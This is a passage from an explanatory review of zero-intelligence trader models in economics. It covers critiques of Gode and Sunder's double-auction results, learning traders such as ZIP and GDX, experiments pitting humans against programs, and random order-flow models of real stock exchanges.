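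For this reason, Tubaro objects to part of Gjerstad and Shachat's proof. They construct utility functions for which the experimental demand and supply curves are the optimal choices, so she thinks they assume perfect rationality from the start. Her objection to their derivation of the curves seems fair, but it doesn't affect the inequality above. That step only compares the buyer's position before and after one trade, so nobody has to find the best trade available. Both sides therefore agree that the traders must be able to tell a gain from a loss and refuse the loss.

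### Which unit goes first

Tubaro sees another element of rationality in the rule that traders with several units had to trade the most profitable ones first. A double auction does not require this order, as the economist John Duffy had noted in 2006.

Dupuit's example of a household buying water shows why this order is a matter of behavior. The household values the first two hectoliters, for personal needs, at 50 francs each. It values the next two, for scrubbing the house, at 20 each, and the last 80, for a fountain, at 1 each. When the price rises, the household turns off the fountain first. If it gave up its drinking water and kept the fountain running, it would be acting irrationally, even if it never paid more for a hectoliter than the hectoliter was worth.

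A cash limit cannot produce this order either. Gjerstad and Shachat consider a buyer who wants several units and whose budget is the sum of their values. If the units are worth 10 and 6, the budget is 16, so the buyer could bid 12 for the first unit. To prevent this, somebody has to compare each bid with the value of the unit it is for.

The order of units matters less to the result than the no-loss constraint. Tubaro reports that in 1993 Gode and Sunder also ran a version in which each trader had only one unit, and that prices still converged and efficiency was high.

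### Is the constraint too weak to matter?

Sunder has since moved some way towards his critics. In the published version of his chapter (2023), he calls the no-loss condition a form of individual rationality, though one so weak it is "almost indistinguishable" from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose. He also assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", which is an ability of the traders rather than a market rule.

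In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder had offered a more general defense, which they call the duality of rules and behavior. The same outcome can be described as the result of either one. For example, we can say that sellers choose the highest bid or that the market gives it priority. Similarly, we can say that the market rejects bids above a price ceiling or that traders submit only valid bids.

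These examples work because the exchange has the information it needs, which is the ceiling and all the bids. Unlike Gode and Sunder's software, it does not have each buyer's value for a unit, so it cannot apply the no-loss constraint on the buyer's behalf. The paper introduces the rule that traders "avoid losses" in its description of trader behavior and includes the ceiling among the market rules.

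Sunder is right that the constraint takes very little thought to follow, since the trader only has to compare a price with one number. But it can still have a large effect. In the five-unit market, efficiency would fall to 33 percent if traders with 4 to spare ignored it, even if every payment cleared. The two kinds of constraint are hard to tell apart only when traders have little more cash than the good is worth to them.

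### A new price after every trade

The other disputed assumption, that every trade cancels the standing orders, takes up one sentence of the 1993 article. LiCalzi and colleagues call this full resampling because each trader whose order lapses goes back into the queue.

To test its importance, they compared full resampling with the opposite rule, under which orders stay valid until they lead to a trade or the session ends. They ran 500 sessions for each rule and market size. Each trader had one unit to trade, was equally likely to be a buyer or a seller, and chose prices as ZI-C traders do. Values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. A session ended when no trader was left in the queue.

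The table shows the average efficiency and how much of the possible gain the markets lost to missed trades and to extramarginal ones.

| Traders | Orders after a trade | Efficiency | Missed trades | Extramarginal trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cancelled | 73.5% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| 40 | Kept | 44.1% | 54.8% | 1.1% |
| 200 | Cancelled | 91.0% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 200 | Kept | 49.7% | 49.5% | 0.8% |
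| 1,000 | Cancelled | 95.0% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | Kept | 51.7% | 47.7% | 0.6% |

With 200 traders, keeping the orders instead of cancelling them cut efficiency from 91 to about 50 percent. Every session with cancelled orders was more efficient (at least 76 percent) than any session with kept orders (at most 68 percent). All the traders obeyed the no-loss constraint under both rules, so this is also strong evidence that individual rationality is not sufficient for efficiency.

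Keeping the orders does so much damage because each trader gets only one random price for the whole session. With values and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium price is about 0.5. A buyer with value 0.9 has a 56 percent chance of bidding below 0.5, and can then trade only with a seller who asks even less. Under full resampling, the buyer draws a new bid whenever somebody else trades.

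Cancelling the orders also has a drawback, shown in the last column. An extramarginal buyer can trade only by beating the best bid on the book, and cancelling bids makes this easier. With 200 traders, the average gap between the best bid and the best ask was 0.33 under full resampling and 0.15 when orders stayed on the book.

LiCalzi and colleagues say that their figures for full resampling match the 1993 results, but 91 percent is well short of the 99 percent that Gode and Sunder reported. Their sessions end sooner, and they consider the effect negligible. It seems not to be negligible in small markets, where missed trades account for nearly all of the loss in their table even with full resampling. Longer sessions would probably have recovered much of that loss.

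The comparison also restricts traders more than a real market does. Simulated traders cannot withdraw or improve an order that stays on the book, whereas Smith's students could shout a better price at any time. The result depends on traders being able to try again, and deleting everybody's orders is one way to give random programs that chance.

### How much cancelling is enough?

In one set of simulations, LiCalzi and colleagues also tried rules between the two extremes, where the market cleared the book after a trade with probability π. With 200 traders, average efficiency was above 90 percent when π was at least 0.7. With 1,000 traders, it was at least 93 percent when π was at least 0.2. So the result does not depend on Gode and Sunder's exact rule, but random traders do need a fair number of new random price draws.

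Another rule cancelled only the orders far from the last price. If the last trade was at price p, orders between γp and γp + (1 − γ) stayed on the book. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.85, for example, the market kept orders between 0.425 and 0.575. For 200 traders, setting γ to 0.85 gave an efficiency of 92.3 percent, slightly better than clearing the whole book.

The price band did more for fairness. LiCalzi and colleagues added up the profit each trader made, counting no more than that trader would have made at the equilibrium price, and divided the sum by the total profit at that price. They call this share traders' protection. In the hand-run ZI-C period it is 78 percent, compared with an efficiency of 93 percent, mostly because the seller with cost 3 sold at 3.56 instead of 5.50. In the simulations with 200 traders, it was 43 percent when the market kept all orders, 71 percent when it cancelled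 all of them, and 77 percent with the best price band.

### What is left of the claim about institutions

The two criticisms affect Gode and Sunder's claim differently. An exchange cannot enforce the no-loss constraint because it does not know the traders' values, but it can cancel orders or invite new ones without that knowledge. Repeated bidding can therefore be a market rule, and Sunder includes it in his list of the rules that make double auctions efficient. LiCalzi and colleagues conclude that their finding narrows the 1993 claim but does not refute it. Markets may be able to make up for their traders' limitations if their rules provide enough chances to trade.

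Comparisons between market rules also hold however the dispute over the no-loss constraint is settled, as long as the traders are the same under each rule. For example, LiCalzi and Pellizzari found that the continuous double auction outperformed the other rules they tested, both with and without resampling. Their traders refused losses throughout, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether that refusal is attributed to the traders or to the market.

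The claim that efficiency is independent of the traders' motivation is harder to defend, since refusing a loss is a motive, however modest. Simple subtraction also can't divide the credit for efficiency between the auction rules and the refusal of losses. In the five-unit market, traders who accept losses reach 33 percent efficiency whether they meet in random pairs or in a double auction, so the auction rules seem to contribute nothing. If traders refuse losses, random pairs who keep bidding reach 73 percent on average, and the auction rules can improve on this by favoring the right traders.

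The claim that learning hardly matters depends on the resampling rule, under which the market cancels all orders after each trade. LiCalzi and Pellizzari compared random traders with traders who learn, and found that learning raised efficiency sharply when orders stayed on the book but lowered it slightly under resampling. Gode and Sunder found that human abilities added almost nothing, but they tested those abilities under resampling, which already gave random traders many chances to correct a bad price.

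In his 2022 draft, Sunder writes that "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient" for an efficient allocation. The evidence supports this version better than the original, provided that traders can also try again after an unlucky price.

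## Where do people succeed and random traders fail?

Sunder's weaker claim is about allocation, meaning who ends up with the goods. Random traders do much worse on prices, as one change to the five-unit market shows.

Suppose the buyers still have values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, but all five sellers have a cost of 5. The competitive price is then 5, because at any higher price all five sellers want to trade and at most three buyers do. ZI-C traders will always reach 100 percent efficiency if the period is long enough, because only the buyers with values 10, 8 and 6 can trade, and it doesn't matter which seller each of them finds. But no seller asks for less than 5, so every trade is above the competitive price. High prices can't be offset by low ones, as they tend to be in the original market.

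### Efficient at the wrong price

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) argued that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price of random traders can be far from equilibrium, and that the probabilities of the bids and asks determine the size of the gap. They concluded that Gode and Sunder's results were artefacts of the experimental setup.

The market with identical sellers is simple enough to calculate the gap for the first trade. As in the hand-run period, each draw picks one of the ten traders at random, and no price may exceed 11.

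1. Choose a price, say 6, and call an order serious if it is an ask of 6 or less or a bid of 6 or more. No trade can happen until somebody has posted a serious order.
2. If the first serious order is an ask, the best ask is at most 6 from then on, so the trade takes place at 6 or less. If it is a bid, the trade takes place at 6 or more.
3. Half of all draws pick a seller, who asks for 6 or less one time in six. The chance of a serious ask is therefore 8.3 percent per draw.
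4. The buyer with value 10 bids at least 6 in 4 percent of all draws, and the buyer with value 8 does so in 2.5 percent. The chance of a serious bid is therefore 6.5 percent.
5. The first serious order is an ask with probability 8.3/(8.3 + 6.5), or 56 percent.

So there is a 44 percent chance that the first trade costs more than 6. Repeating the calculation for every possible price gives an average of 6.19, compared with a competitive price of 5. In the original five-unit market, where supply and demand mirror each other, the average is exactly the equilibrium price of 5.50.

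A simulation by Brewer and colleagues shows a similar gap in a larger market. The six highest buyer values fell from 140 to 65 in steps of 15, while seller costs rose from 30 in steps of only 5, and the competitive price was between 55 and 60. Over 1,000 periods, random traders paid 67.0 on average, but the last trade of each period averaged 52.6, so prices typically started too high and ended too low. The traders also made about seven trades per period, one more than in equilibrium.

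In Smith's market with identical sellers, his paid students reached the equilibrium price exactly. Random traders would practically never do this, however many periods they played.

### Traders that learn from prices

Cliff and Bruten proposed a program called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence plus", which also varies its prices at random but adjusts them to what it observes. They did not conclude that traders have to be clever. De Luca and Cliff (2011) explain in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* that a ZIP buyer keeps a profit margin, the gap between its value and the price it is willing to bid, and changes that margin in response to market events.

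- If somebody trades at a price below the buyer's own current bid, the buyer raises its margin and bids less.
- If another buyer accepts an ask above that bid, or another buyer's higher bid fails to attract a seller, the buyer lowers its margin and bids more.

Sellers follow the same rules in reverse. The size of each change comes from the Widrow-Hoff rule, an elementary method of machine learning:

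change = β × (target − current price).

The target is close to the price the trader has just observed, and β is the trader's learning rate. Suppose a buyer with value 10 is willing to bid 6, has a learning rate of 0.3 and uses each observed price as the exact target. After a trade at 5, the bid falls by 0.3 × 1 to 5.70. If somebody then accepts an ask of 7, the bid rises by 0.3 × 1.30 to 6.09. ZIP also blends each change with the previous one, so that a single odd price does not move the bid too far.

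In the market with five identical sellers, two cannot find a buyer. Unlike random sellers, ZIP sellers in this position lower their asks whenever a rival accepts less than they are asking, which pushes prices down towards 5.

Cliff and Bruten ran ZIP traders in markets similar to Smith's and to Gode and Sunder's, and found prices significantly closer to the human data than those of ZI traders. They presented ZIP as a "slight upward revision" of the intelligence needed for equilibrium. Their simulations show that this much learning is enough in those markets, but not that people learn this way or that no simpler rule would work.

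In 1998 Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut published a program that comes closer to the textbook trader. It estimates the chance that a bid will succeed from recent history and then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit. For a bid of p, De Luca and Cliff give the estimate as

(accepted bids at or below p + asks at or below p) / (the same sum + rejected bids at or above p).

An accepted bid of 5 suggests that a bid of 6 would also have succeeded, and a rejected bid of 6 suggests that a bid of 5 would also have failed. Suppose a buyer with value 10 has recently seen accepted bids of 5 and 6, rejected bids of 3, 4 and 5, and asks of 6 and 8. The buyer can use this history to estimate how likely each possible bid is to succeed.

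| Bid | Estimated chance | Profit if it succeeds | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 5 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |

The program fills in the chances for prices between those it has seen, and here it would bid about 6.

### Markets that never run dry

Random traders' prices converge within a period because those with the most to gain tend to leave first (the Marshallian path). Brewer and colleagues tested whether people's prices converge for the same reason, using a market in which nobody's departure changes supply or demand.

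Each participant's screen had a public half, where people traded with one another, and a private half, where only the experimenter made offers. A buyer bought a unit on the public half and sold it to the experimenter on the private half, at a price that served as the buyer's value. The software passed each offer to another buyer as soon as it was used, or after two minutes if it wasn't. Sellers' costs circulated in the same way. Some buyer therefore always had an offer of 140, however many trades had taken place.

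Sixteen Caltech undergraduates took part in each of three sessions, which lasted two to three hours and paid about $30 on average. They knew that new offers could appear at any time, but not that the offers were circulating. The sessions had no trading periods. The experimenters changed the values and costs once or twice per session without announcing it.

With ZI-C traders, every trade in such a market is like the first trade of a period, so the distribution of prices doesn't change. For the first set of values and costs, the calculation used for the five identical sellers gives an average price of about 77 with a price limit of 200, and about 80 with a limit of 250, if every unit is equally likely to come up. The average over 1.56 million simulated trades was 78.3.

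The table compares people with random traders. It leaves out one set of values and costs under which people made only 49 trades. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Set | Competitive price | People, first 100 trades | People, last 38 to 93 trades | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–60 | 81.2 (9.2) | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26.0) |
| 3 | 55–60 | 85.1 (7.4) | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (40.7) |
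| 4 | 180–185 | 159.5 (12.9) | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31.0) |
| 5 | 80–85 | 114.3 (9.9) | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (40.6) |
| 6 | 205–210 | 183.9 (15.7) | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (31.9) |

People's prices moved towards the competitive price in every row, and their spread shrank, usually by two-thirds or more. When the experimenters changed the values, people's prices moved towards the new equilibrium. Random traders' prices did none of this. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the Marshallian path explains convergence among random traders but not among people, who must bring some further, unidentified element of rationality to the market.

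The evidence that people do better than random traders is strong for the spread of prices and weaker for their level. People did not reach the competitive price in any of the rows, and in set 5 their prices were still about 20 above it. In sets 4 and 6 their final average was only about 3 or 4 closer to it than the random traders' average.

Brewer and colleagues explain the remaining gap by redefining equilibrium. Their velocity-adjusted equilibrium counts each unit as many times as it came up for trade. A buyer's unit worth 200 trades quickly and soon comes up again, so it adds more to demand than a unit that goes untraded for two minutes. The adjusted price fits the human prices better than the ordinary competitive price does. It is also close to the random traders' average prices, which the experimenters found puzzling.

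Much of this fit is probably built into the definition. If a market settles at any single price, say 76, and nobody trades at a loss, then every unit traded was worth at least 76 to its buyer and cost its seller at most 76. If we count each unit once per trade, demand and supply at 76 both equal the number of trades. The adjusted equilibrium therefore includes 76, whatever the values and costs were, and only offers that expired unused can disturb the match. Random traders don't settle on one price, but their trades must also lie between cost and value, which keeps the adjusted equilibrium near the middle of their prices.

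The comparison between sets 1 and 3, which have the same competitive price but different final prices, favors the new definition most clearly. However, the average price in set 3 was still falling by about two per hundred trades when the experimenters changed the values after 466 trades, while prices in set 1 had more time to settle.

### More than one market, more than one good

All of these experiments concern a single good. In *Tracking the Invisible Hand* (2000), Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder extended Gode and Sunder's result to several interacting markets. The no-loss constraint is harder to apply in linked markets, because a middleman who buys in one market to sell in the next has no card with a value on it. A unit is worth whatever it sells for in the next market, so he needs to know something about prices there to avoid a loss.

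Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, simulated two groups of traders with different tastes and different holdings of two goods, X and Y. The traders swapped one good for the other, so the value of a unit depended on how much of each good they already held. Economists draw every possible division of the goods as a point in a rectangle called the Edgeworth box. The points where no swap can help one group without hurting the other form a line called the contract curve. All these points are efficient, but usually only one is the competitive equilibrium.

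The random traders in this simulation propose small swaps at random rates, but only those that would leave them no worse off. In all four simulated economies they ended within half a step of the contract curve, as expected from the theorem of Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, since these traders, unlike those of 1993, can keep trading in both directions. However, they ended around a point on the curve other than the competitive equilibrium.

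One of the four economies shows why. Group 1 starts with 80 percent of X and 10 percent of Y, and group 2 has the rest. With the tastes the simulation assigns, group 1 would sell a little X for as little as 0.08 units of Y per unit, while group 2 would pay up to 18. The competitive price is 1.46. The program picks each price at random as the angle of a line in the box, and the angle halfway between these two limits corresponds to a price of about 1.03. Group 1 therefore tends to sell its first units below the competitive price. Prices then rise and finish close to the competitive price, but group 1 does not recover its early losses. The final allocation is efficient but leaves group 1 poorer than in the competitive equilibrium.

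Gode and colleagues also ran one session with 28 people, who walked around a room swapping red and green chips. Twenty-six ended up better off, and the groups' average holdings came close to the contract curve. The average price was 0.64 green chips per red chip, against a competitive price of 0.49. The participants traded for only one round and had no chance to learn, so we can't tell from this session whether people would be better than random traders at finding the equilibrium in such an economy.

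### People against programs

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports the first laboratory experiments in which people traded against programs. The programs were based on ZIP and on Gjerstad and Dickhaut's method, and they made larger gains than the people in all six sessions. This surprised the IBM researchers, because markets with only people or only programs had come close to full efficiency.

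Das and colleagues also found that trading persisted far from the equilibrium price in the mixed markets, whereas prices had converged reliably in the unmixed ones. So a market with two kinds of trader may not reach equilibrium, even if markets with only one kind do.

De Luca and Cliff repeated the experiment ten years later with six people and six programs per session. Each person had the same values or costs as one of the programs. The participants had no professional experience of electronic trading. Each received £20, and the two best traders earned bonuses. Two sessions used ZIP and two used GDX, a later version of Gjerstad and Dickhaut's program that also decides whether to save a unit for a better trade later. The table gives each group's profit as a share of what it would have earned at the equilibrium price.

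| Program | Programs' profit | People's profit | Efficiency of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 101.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| ZIP | 103.7% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| GDX | 105.5% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| GDX | 107.4% | 80.9% | 94.3% |

A figure above 100 percent means that the programs took part of the gains that people would have made at the equilibrium price. GDX took more than ZIP, but the market as a whole was less efficient with GDX. Its total efficiency was 92 to 94 percent, lower than Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved, though in different markets. One plausible reason is that GDX held out for better prices, so some good trades never took place. More skilled traders can therefore make a market less efficient.

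These results do not show that the programs reasoned better than people in general, because there were only four sessions, the human traders were beginners, and the programs could act once a second. De Luca and Cliff also noticed that in each session nearly all the buyers did better than all the sellers, or the reverse. They had not seen this pattern in markets made up only of programs and suspected that mixing people and programs caused it.

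### How much is a better strategy worth?

Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, tested how much one trader can gain by thinking when everybody else trades at random. They simulated a market for a security whose value drifts over time, with sixteen ordinary traders and a market maker, a dealer who always offers both to buy and to sell.

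The random traders in this simulation were more capable than ZI-C. Each drew a target profit at random from a fixed range, for example between 380 and 420, and priced its order to earn it. Most versions would also trade at once if the best available price offered at least half of that profit. Wright and Wellman started with ten such strategies and used simulations to find mixtures in which no trader could gain by switching to another of the ten.

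They then replaced one trader with a program that used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. The program could switch among the ten strategies each time it came to the market, depending on conditions such as the profit available at the current price. After a million practice games, it beat all 20 of the mixtures and single strategies it faced.

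The learning program's margin over the random traders was small, however. In one example it earned 468.1 on average and they earned 461.8, a difference of 1.4 percent. Several badly chosen random strategies lost more than that. The program's gain averaged 4.7 with the full set of ten strategies, but was 10.9 when the random traders could not take a good price on sight. Most of what the program knew was apparently worth little more than that one simple reaction to the market.

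Wright and Wellman take their results as support for using well-tuned random traders in market simulations. Such a trader does no optimizing itself, but the researchers did a good deal of it beforehand when they chose the range of profits. The results also measure one trader's earnings, not whether prices converge.

### Predicting efficiency without seeing the values

Human markets depend heavily on what people can see and how often they have played, neither of which affects a ZI-C trader. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* uses the 104 laboratory markets of Ikica and colleagues to study this from the position of an exchange, which knows the bids, asks and prices but not the traders' values. In about 20 of these markets, first-round efficiency was below 60 percent, with few trades or none. In most of those, people could not see anyone else's bids, asks or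 prices.

The study trained statistical models on half of the markets and tested how well they predicted efficiency in the other half. The table gives each method's typical error as a percentage of actual efficiency.

| Method | First round, before any trade | Later rounds, after a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the market is fully efficient | 50% | 13% |
| Use the typical efficiency of similar markets | 17% | 7% |
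| Best model using bids and asks | 17% | 7% |

The best model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It did hardly better than the method in the middle row, which ignored bids and asks and used only the market's rules, the round and the number of trades so far. Within the model, such facts about the setting also carried about three times as much weight as all the bids and asks together. The most important were whether traders could see one another's prices and how many rounds they had played.

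The study presents this as a proof of concept. The test markets came from the same experiment as the training markets, so we don't know how well the method would work elsewhere. It would be hard to test on a real exchange, because nobody there knows the values needed to check the prediction.

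## Do real exchanges behave as if orders were random?

Nobody can measure the efficiency of a real exchange, but exchanges record every order. Researchers have used these records to study whether prices behave as they would if orders arrived at random.

### What an order book records

Most stock exchanges run a continuous double auction with two main kinds of order. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the exchange stores the order in a list called the order book until somebody trades with it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately at the best price in the book.

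Suppose the book holds bids at 98 and 99 and asks at 101 and 104, each for one share. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 2, is the bid-ask spread. Someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses this amount. The midprice, halfway between the best bid and the best ask, is 100. If a market order now buys the share offered at 101, the best ask becomes 104, the spread widens to 5 and the midprice rises to 101.50, although nobody has learned anything about the company.

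### A market made of rates

*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tested a model of trading as a stream of random events, based on four assumptions.

- Market orders arrive at an average rate of μ shares per unit of time.
- Limit orders arrive at a rate of α shares per unit of price and time. A buy order is equally likely at any price below the best ask, and a sell order at any price above the best bid.
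- Traders cancel stored orders at a constant rate δ, whatever their price.
- All orders have the same size σ, and buying is as likely as selling.

In the model, the chance of a new order in the next second is always the same, whatever has just happened. One order affects the next only through the order book, where each change in the best prices changes the prices at which new limit orders can be placed.

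The model shares the name "zero intelligence" with Gode and Sunder's programs, but its traders have no values or costs, so the no-loss constraint does not apply.

The predicted average spread is

s = (μ/α) × f(ε), where ε = σδ/μ and f(ε) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86 ε^(3/4).

The ratio μ/α is roughly the width of the price band in which limit orders arrive as fast as market orders use them up. ε measures how fast orders disappear through cancellation relative to trading. If a market order arrives every minute and owners cancel their stored orders after ten minutes on average, ε is 0.1.

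The second prediction concerns price diffusion, the rate at which a wandering price spreads out. If the variance of price changes over a time t is D × t, then D is the diffusion rate. Simulations of the model gave

D = k × μ^(5/2) δ^(1/2) σ^(−1/2) α^(−2), with k a constant.

The table shows what the formulas imply for a market that starts with ε = 0.1.

| Change | Spread multiplied by | Diffusion rate multiplied by |
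|---|---|---|
| Twice as many limit orders | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Twice as many market orders | 1.56 | 5.66 |
| Traders cancel twice as fast | 1.37 | 1.41 |

Limit orders fill the book, and market orders and cancellations empty it. In an emptier book, the best buy and sell prices are further apart and each trade moves them more.

### Eleven London stocks

Farmer and colleagues used records from the London Stock Exchange's electronic order book for eleven stocks, including Vodafone and Shell, from August 1998 to April 2000. The records cover 434 trading days and about six million orders and cancellations. For each stock, they measured the average rates, put them into the model's formulas, and compared the predicted spread and diffusion rate with the actual ones. They had built the model before looking at the data.

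The formulas do not forecast tomorrow's prices. Farmer and colleagues compare the formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but does not predict how any of them will change.

If the model is right, regressing the logarithm of the actual value on the logarithm of the predicted value should give a slope of 1.

| | Slope | Variation across stocks explained |
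|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 96% |
| Price diffusion rate | 1.33 ± 0.25 | 76% |

These are striking numbers for a model without a single decision in it, though they describe only eleven heavily traded stocks.

The way α was measured makes the result for the spread less impressive. The model spreads limit orders evenly over all prices, but real ones cluster near the best prices. Farmer and colleagues therefore counted only orders whose distance from the midprice fell between the 2nd and 60th percentiles. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, and because of it the test can check only how the spread varies between stocks, not its absolute size.

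The window used to measure α may also make the predicted spread depend partly on the actual spread. μ/α equals the width of the window times the ratio of market-order shares to limit-order shares inside it. Farmer and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of limit orders were at the best prices or between them, so the edge of the window lies close to the best price. A stock with a wide spread therefore tends to get a wide window and a high predicted spread. The diffusion rate is probably the fairer test, and the model fits it less well.

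A third result concerns market impact, the amount by which an order moves the price. In ordinary units, the impact curves of the eleven stocks look very different. When Farmer and colleagues rescaled price changes by μ/α and order sizes by μ/δ, as the model suggests, the curves nearly coincided, with an average deviation of about 8 percent. On the common curve, an order sixteen times as large moves the price only about twice as far. A rival theory in which traders maximize profits predicted four times as far. The random model is not entirely right here either, since it predicts that the curve varies with ε more than it actually does.

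### Profits that nobody takes

In the model, a price rise is more likely to be followed by a fall than by another rise. Stored orders are sparse near the midprice and denser further away. After a rise, the price is closer to the dense sell orders above and further from the dense buy orders below, so it falls more easily than it rises. A trader who noticed this could make money by buying after every fall and selling after every rise, at least if the swings were larger than the spread.

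Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that their model implies profit opportunities that do not exist on the exchange. Traders in the model do not look for these opportunities, while people in a real market do and tend to remove them by trading on them.

They also drew a prediction from this failure. If the auction by itself makes prices reverse, and real price changes are nearly uncorrelated, then something in the real order flow must offset the reversals, so buy orders should tend to follow buy orders. Real orders do show this pattern. *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (Mike and Farmer, 2007) reports that the direction of one order helps to predict the direction of another 10,000 transactions later, which can be several weeks.

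Such runs occur partly because investors split a large purchase into many small orders to avoid pushing up the price. Ravagnani and Lillo (2025), in *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model*, tested how the random model reacts to these purchases. They set its rates using about 170,000 events from one day of trading in Tesla shares in January 2015, then added a buyer who sent small market orders at regular intervals.

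The model's average spread was fairly close to the real one, though slightly too low. But each small buy order raised the price by about five cents, no matter how many had come before, so 100 of them, about 10,000 shares in total, raised the price of a $210 share by about $5. The price then stayed at its new level. In real markets, each further order moves the price less than the last, and the price falls back partway when the buying stops. A market maker in the model could also profit from the random traders, which competition would presumably prevent in a real market.

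Ravagnani and Lillo then changed one assumption. Instead of being always one half, the probability that a new limit order is a sell order became

1 / (1 + e^(−cR)),

where R measures how much the price has risen recently and c is the strength of the reaction. If cR is 0.5, for example, 62 percent of new limit orders are offers to sell. With this change, the price rose steeply at first and then more slowly, and it fell back after the purchase ended. They interpret the formula as the behavior of investors who will not sell below a certain price and place their orders when the market gets close to it. Such an investor resembles one of Smith's sellers with a number on a card. The model became more realistic once its traders cared about the price.

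### Averages and whole price series

Farmer and colleagues looked at averages for each stock. Other researchers wanted random traders to reproduce "stylized facts", the regularities economists find in most price series. For example, large price changes are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and volatile periods tend to cluster.

Brandouy, Corelli, Veryzhenko and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the "zero is enough" hypothesis*, agree that random traders can generate such regularities qualitatively, but find that they have no quantitative predictive power. In most cases the simulated prices moved unrealistically within the day. The researchers got realistic values only by restricting the traders' choices so much that it was hard to call them random, and even then they could not reproduce actual price series. They conclude that stylized facts produced by random traders are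 useless for financial engineering.

In *Agent's minimal intelligence calibration for realistic market dynamics*, Veryzhenko, Brandouy and Mathieu show the size of the problem for one stock, BNP Paribas, on 1 August 2002. They simulated the Paris exchange with three kinds of trader. The first drew prices at random around the day's average, the second drew them from fixed ranges for buyers and sellers, and the third followed a curve shaped like the day's price path, with random noise added. Excess kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are and is zero for a bell curve.

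| | Typical size of a return | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Real prices | 0.06% | 21.3 |
| Random around the day's average | 1.60% | 0.6 |
| Random within fixed ranges | 0.24% | 3.0 |
| Noise around a drawn price path | 0.10% | 12.8 |

The purely random traders moved the price by about 75 cents at a time, on a day when the real price stayed within a range of 1.75 euros. The jumps were this large partly because the traders in this program ignored the current price. In Farmer and colleagues' model, new orders are placed above or below the current best price, which makes the jumps smaller. The traders in the last row came closest, but only because the researchers had programmed them with roughly where the price would go that day.

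The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mike and Farmer say that the earlier model gets neither the absolute size of spreads and volatility nor the shape of their distributions right. A bank needs that shape to estimate its worst possible loss, but it may not be needed to explain why one stock has a wider spread than another. The evidence for these narrower uses is more favorable. *Estimation of Zero Intelligence Models by L1 Data* (2015) tested several random-order models on 54 combinations of stock and exchange and found substantial predictive power, especially for heavily traded stocks. More complicated versions did not predict significantly better than one with constant rates.

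Mike and Farmer tried to get the distributions right by replacing each random assumption with a pattern measured in real orders, such as the long runs of buying and selling. They built the model on one stock, AstraZeneca, and tested it on 24 others. Without being fitted to the prices themselves, it predicted the size and distribution of spreads and price changes very well for stocks with low volatility and small price steps, but not for the others. Mike and Farmer leave open whether the patterns come from rational calculation or from something else.

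### What a successful prediction says about the traders

When the first version of the London study appeared, Ball wrote in *Stock market traders show signs of zero intelligence* (*Nature*, 2003) that economic fluctuations "appear to result from random decisions". But Farmer and colleagues had written, "We do not mean to claim that market participants are unintelligent".

Suppose random orders, arriving at the measured rates, produce about the same average spread as the real orders. Then the average spread depends little on why traders sent those orders, or on how cleverly they timed them. It follows that the spread is poor evidence about the traders, in the same way that high efficiency was poor evidence that Smith's students were maximizing. It does not follow that the traders have no strategy. Wakatsuki and Kanazawa (2025), in *Mean-field theory of the Santa Fe model revisited*, describe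 the random model as a "null model", a starting point before researchers add strategic behavior. (They also found an error in the theory's original law for price diffusion. Farmer and colleagues' test used a separate formula for short-run diffusion, so the error does not seem to affect it.)

Strategy can also enter the model through the rates. When traders fear bad news, they may cancel their orders faster, and the formula then correctly gives a wider spread. But the model takes the faster cancellation as given. Farmer and colleagues call this approach divide and conquer. They explain prices from the flow of orders and leave for later the harder question of why the flow varies.

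Farmer and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce spreads and volatility by rewarding limit orders. According to the formula, twice as many limit orders would halve the spread if all the other rates stayed the same. If traders collected the reward and then also cancelled twice as fast, the spread would fall by only 32 percent. The model can be used to calculate both outcomes but not to predict which will occur, because that depends on how traders respond to the reward.

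Direct evidence of strategy comes from the same exchange. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 2022 study of London Stock Exchange messages, including failed orders. The study found frequent races, lasting microseconds, in which firms competed to trade at prices that had just become outdated. These races accounted for a substantial share of trading volume. According to *Diffusive Limit of Hawkes Driven Order Book Dynamics With Liquidity Migration* (2025), hedge funds and dealers regularly use models of strategic traders to design their trading programs.

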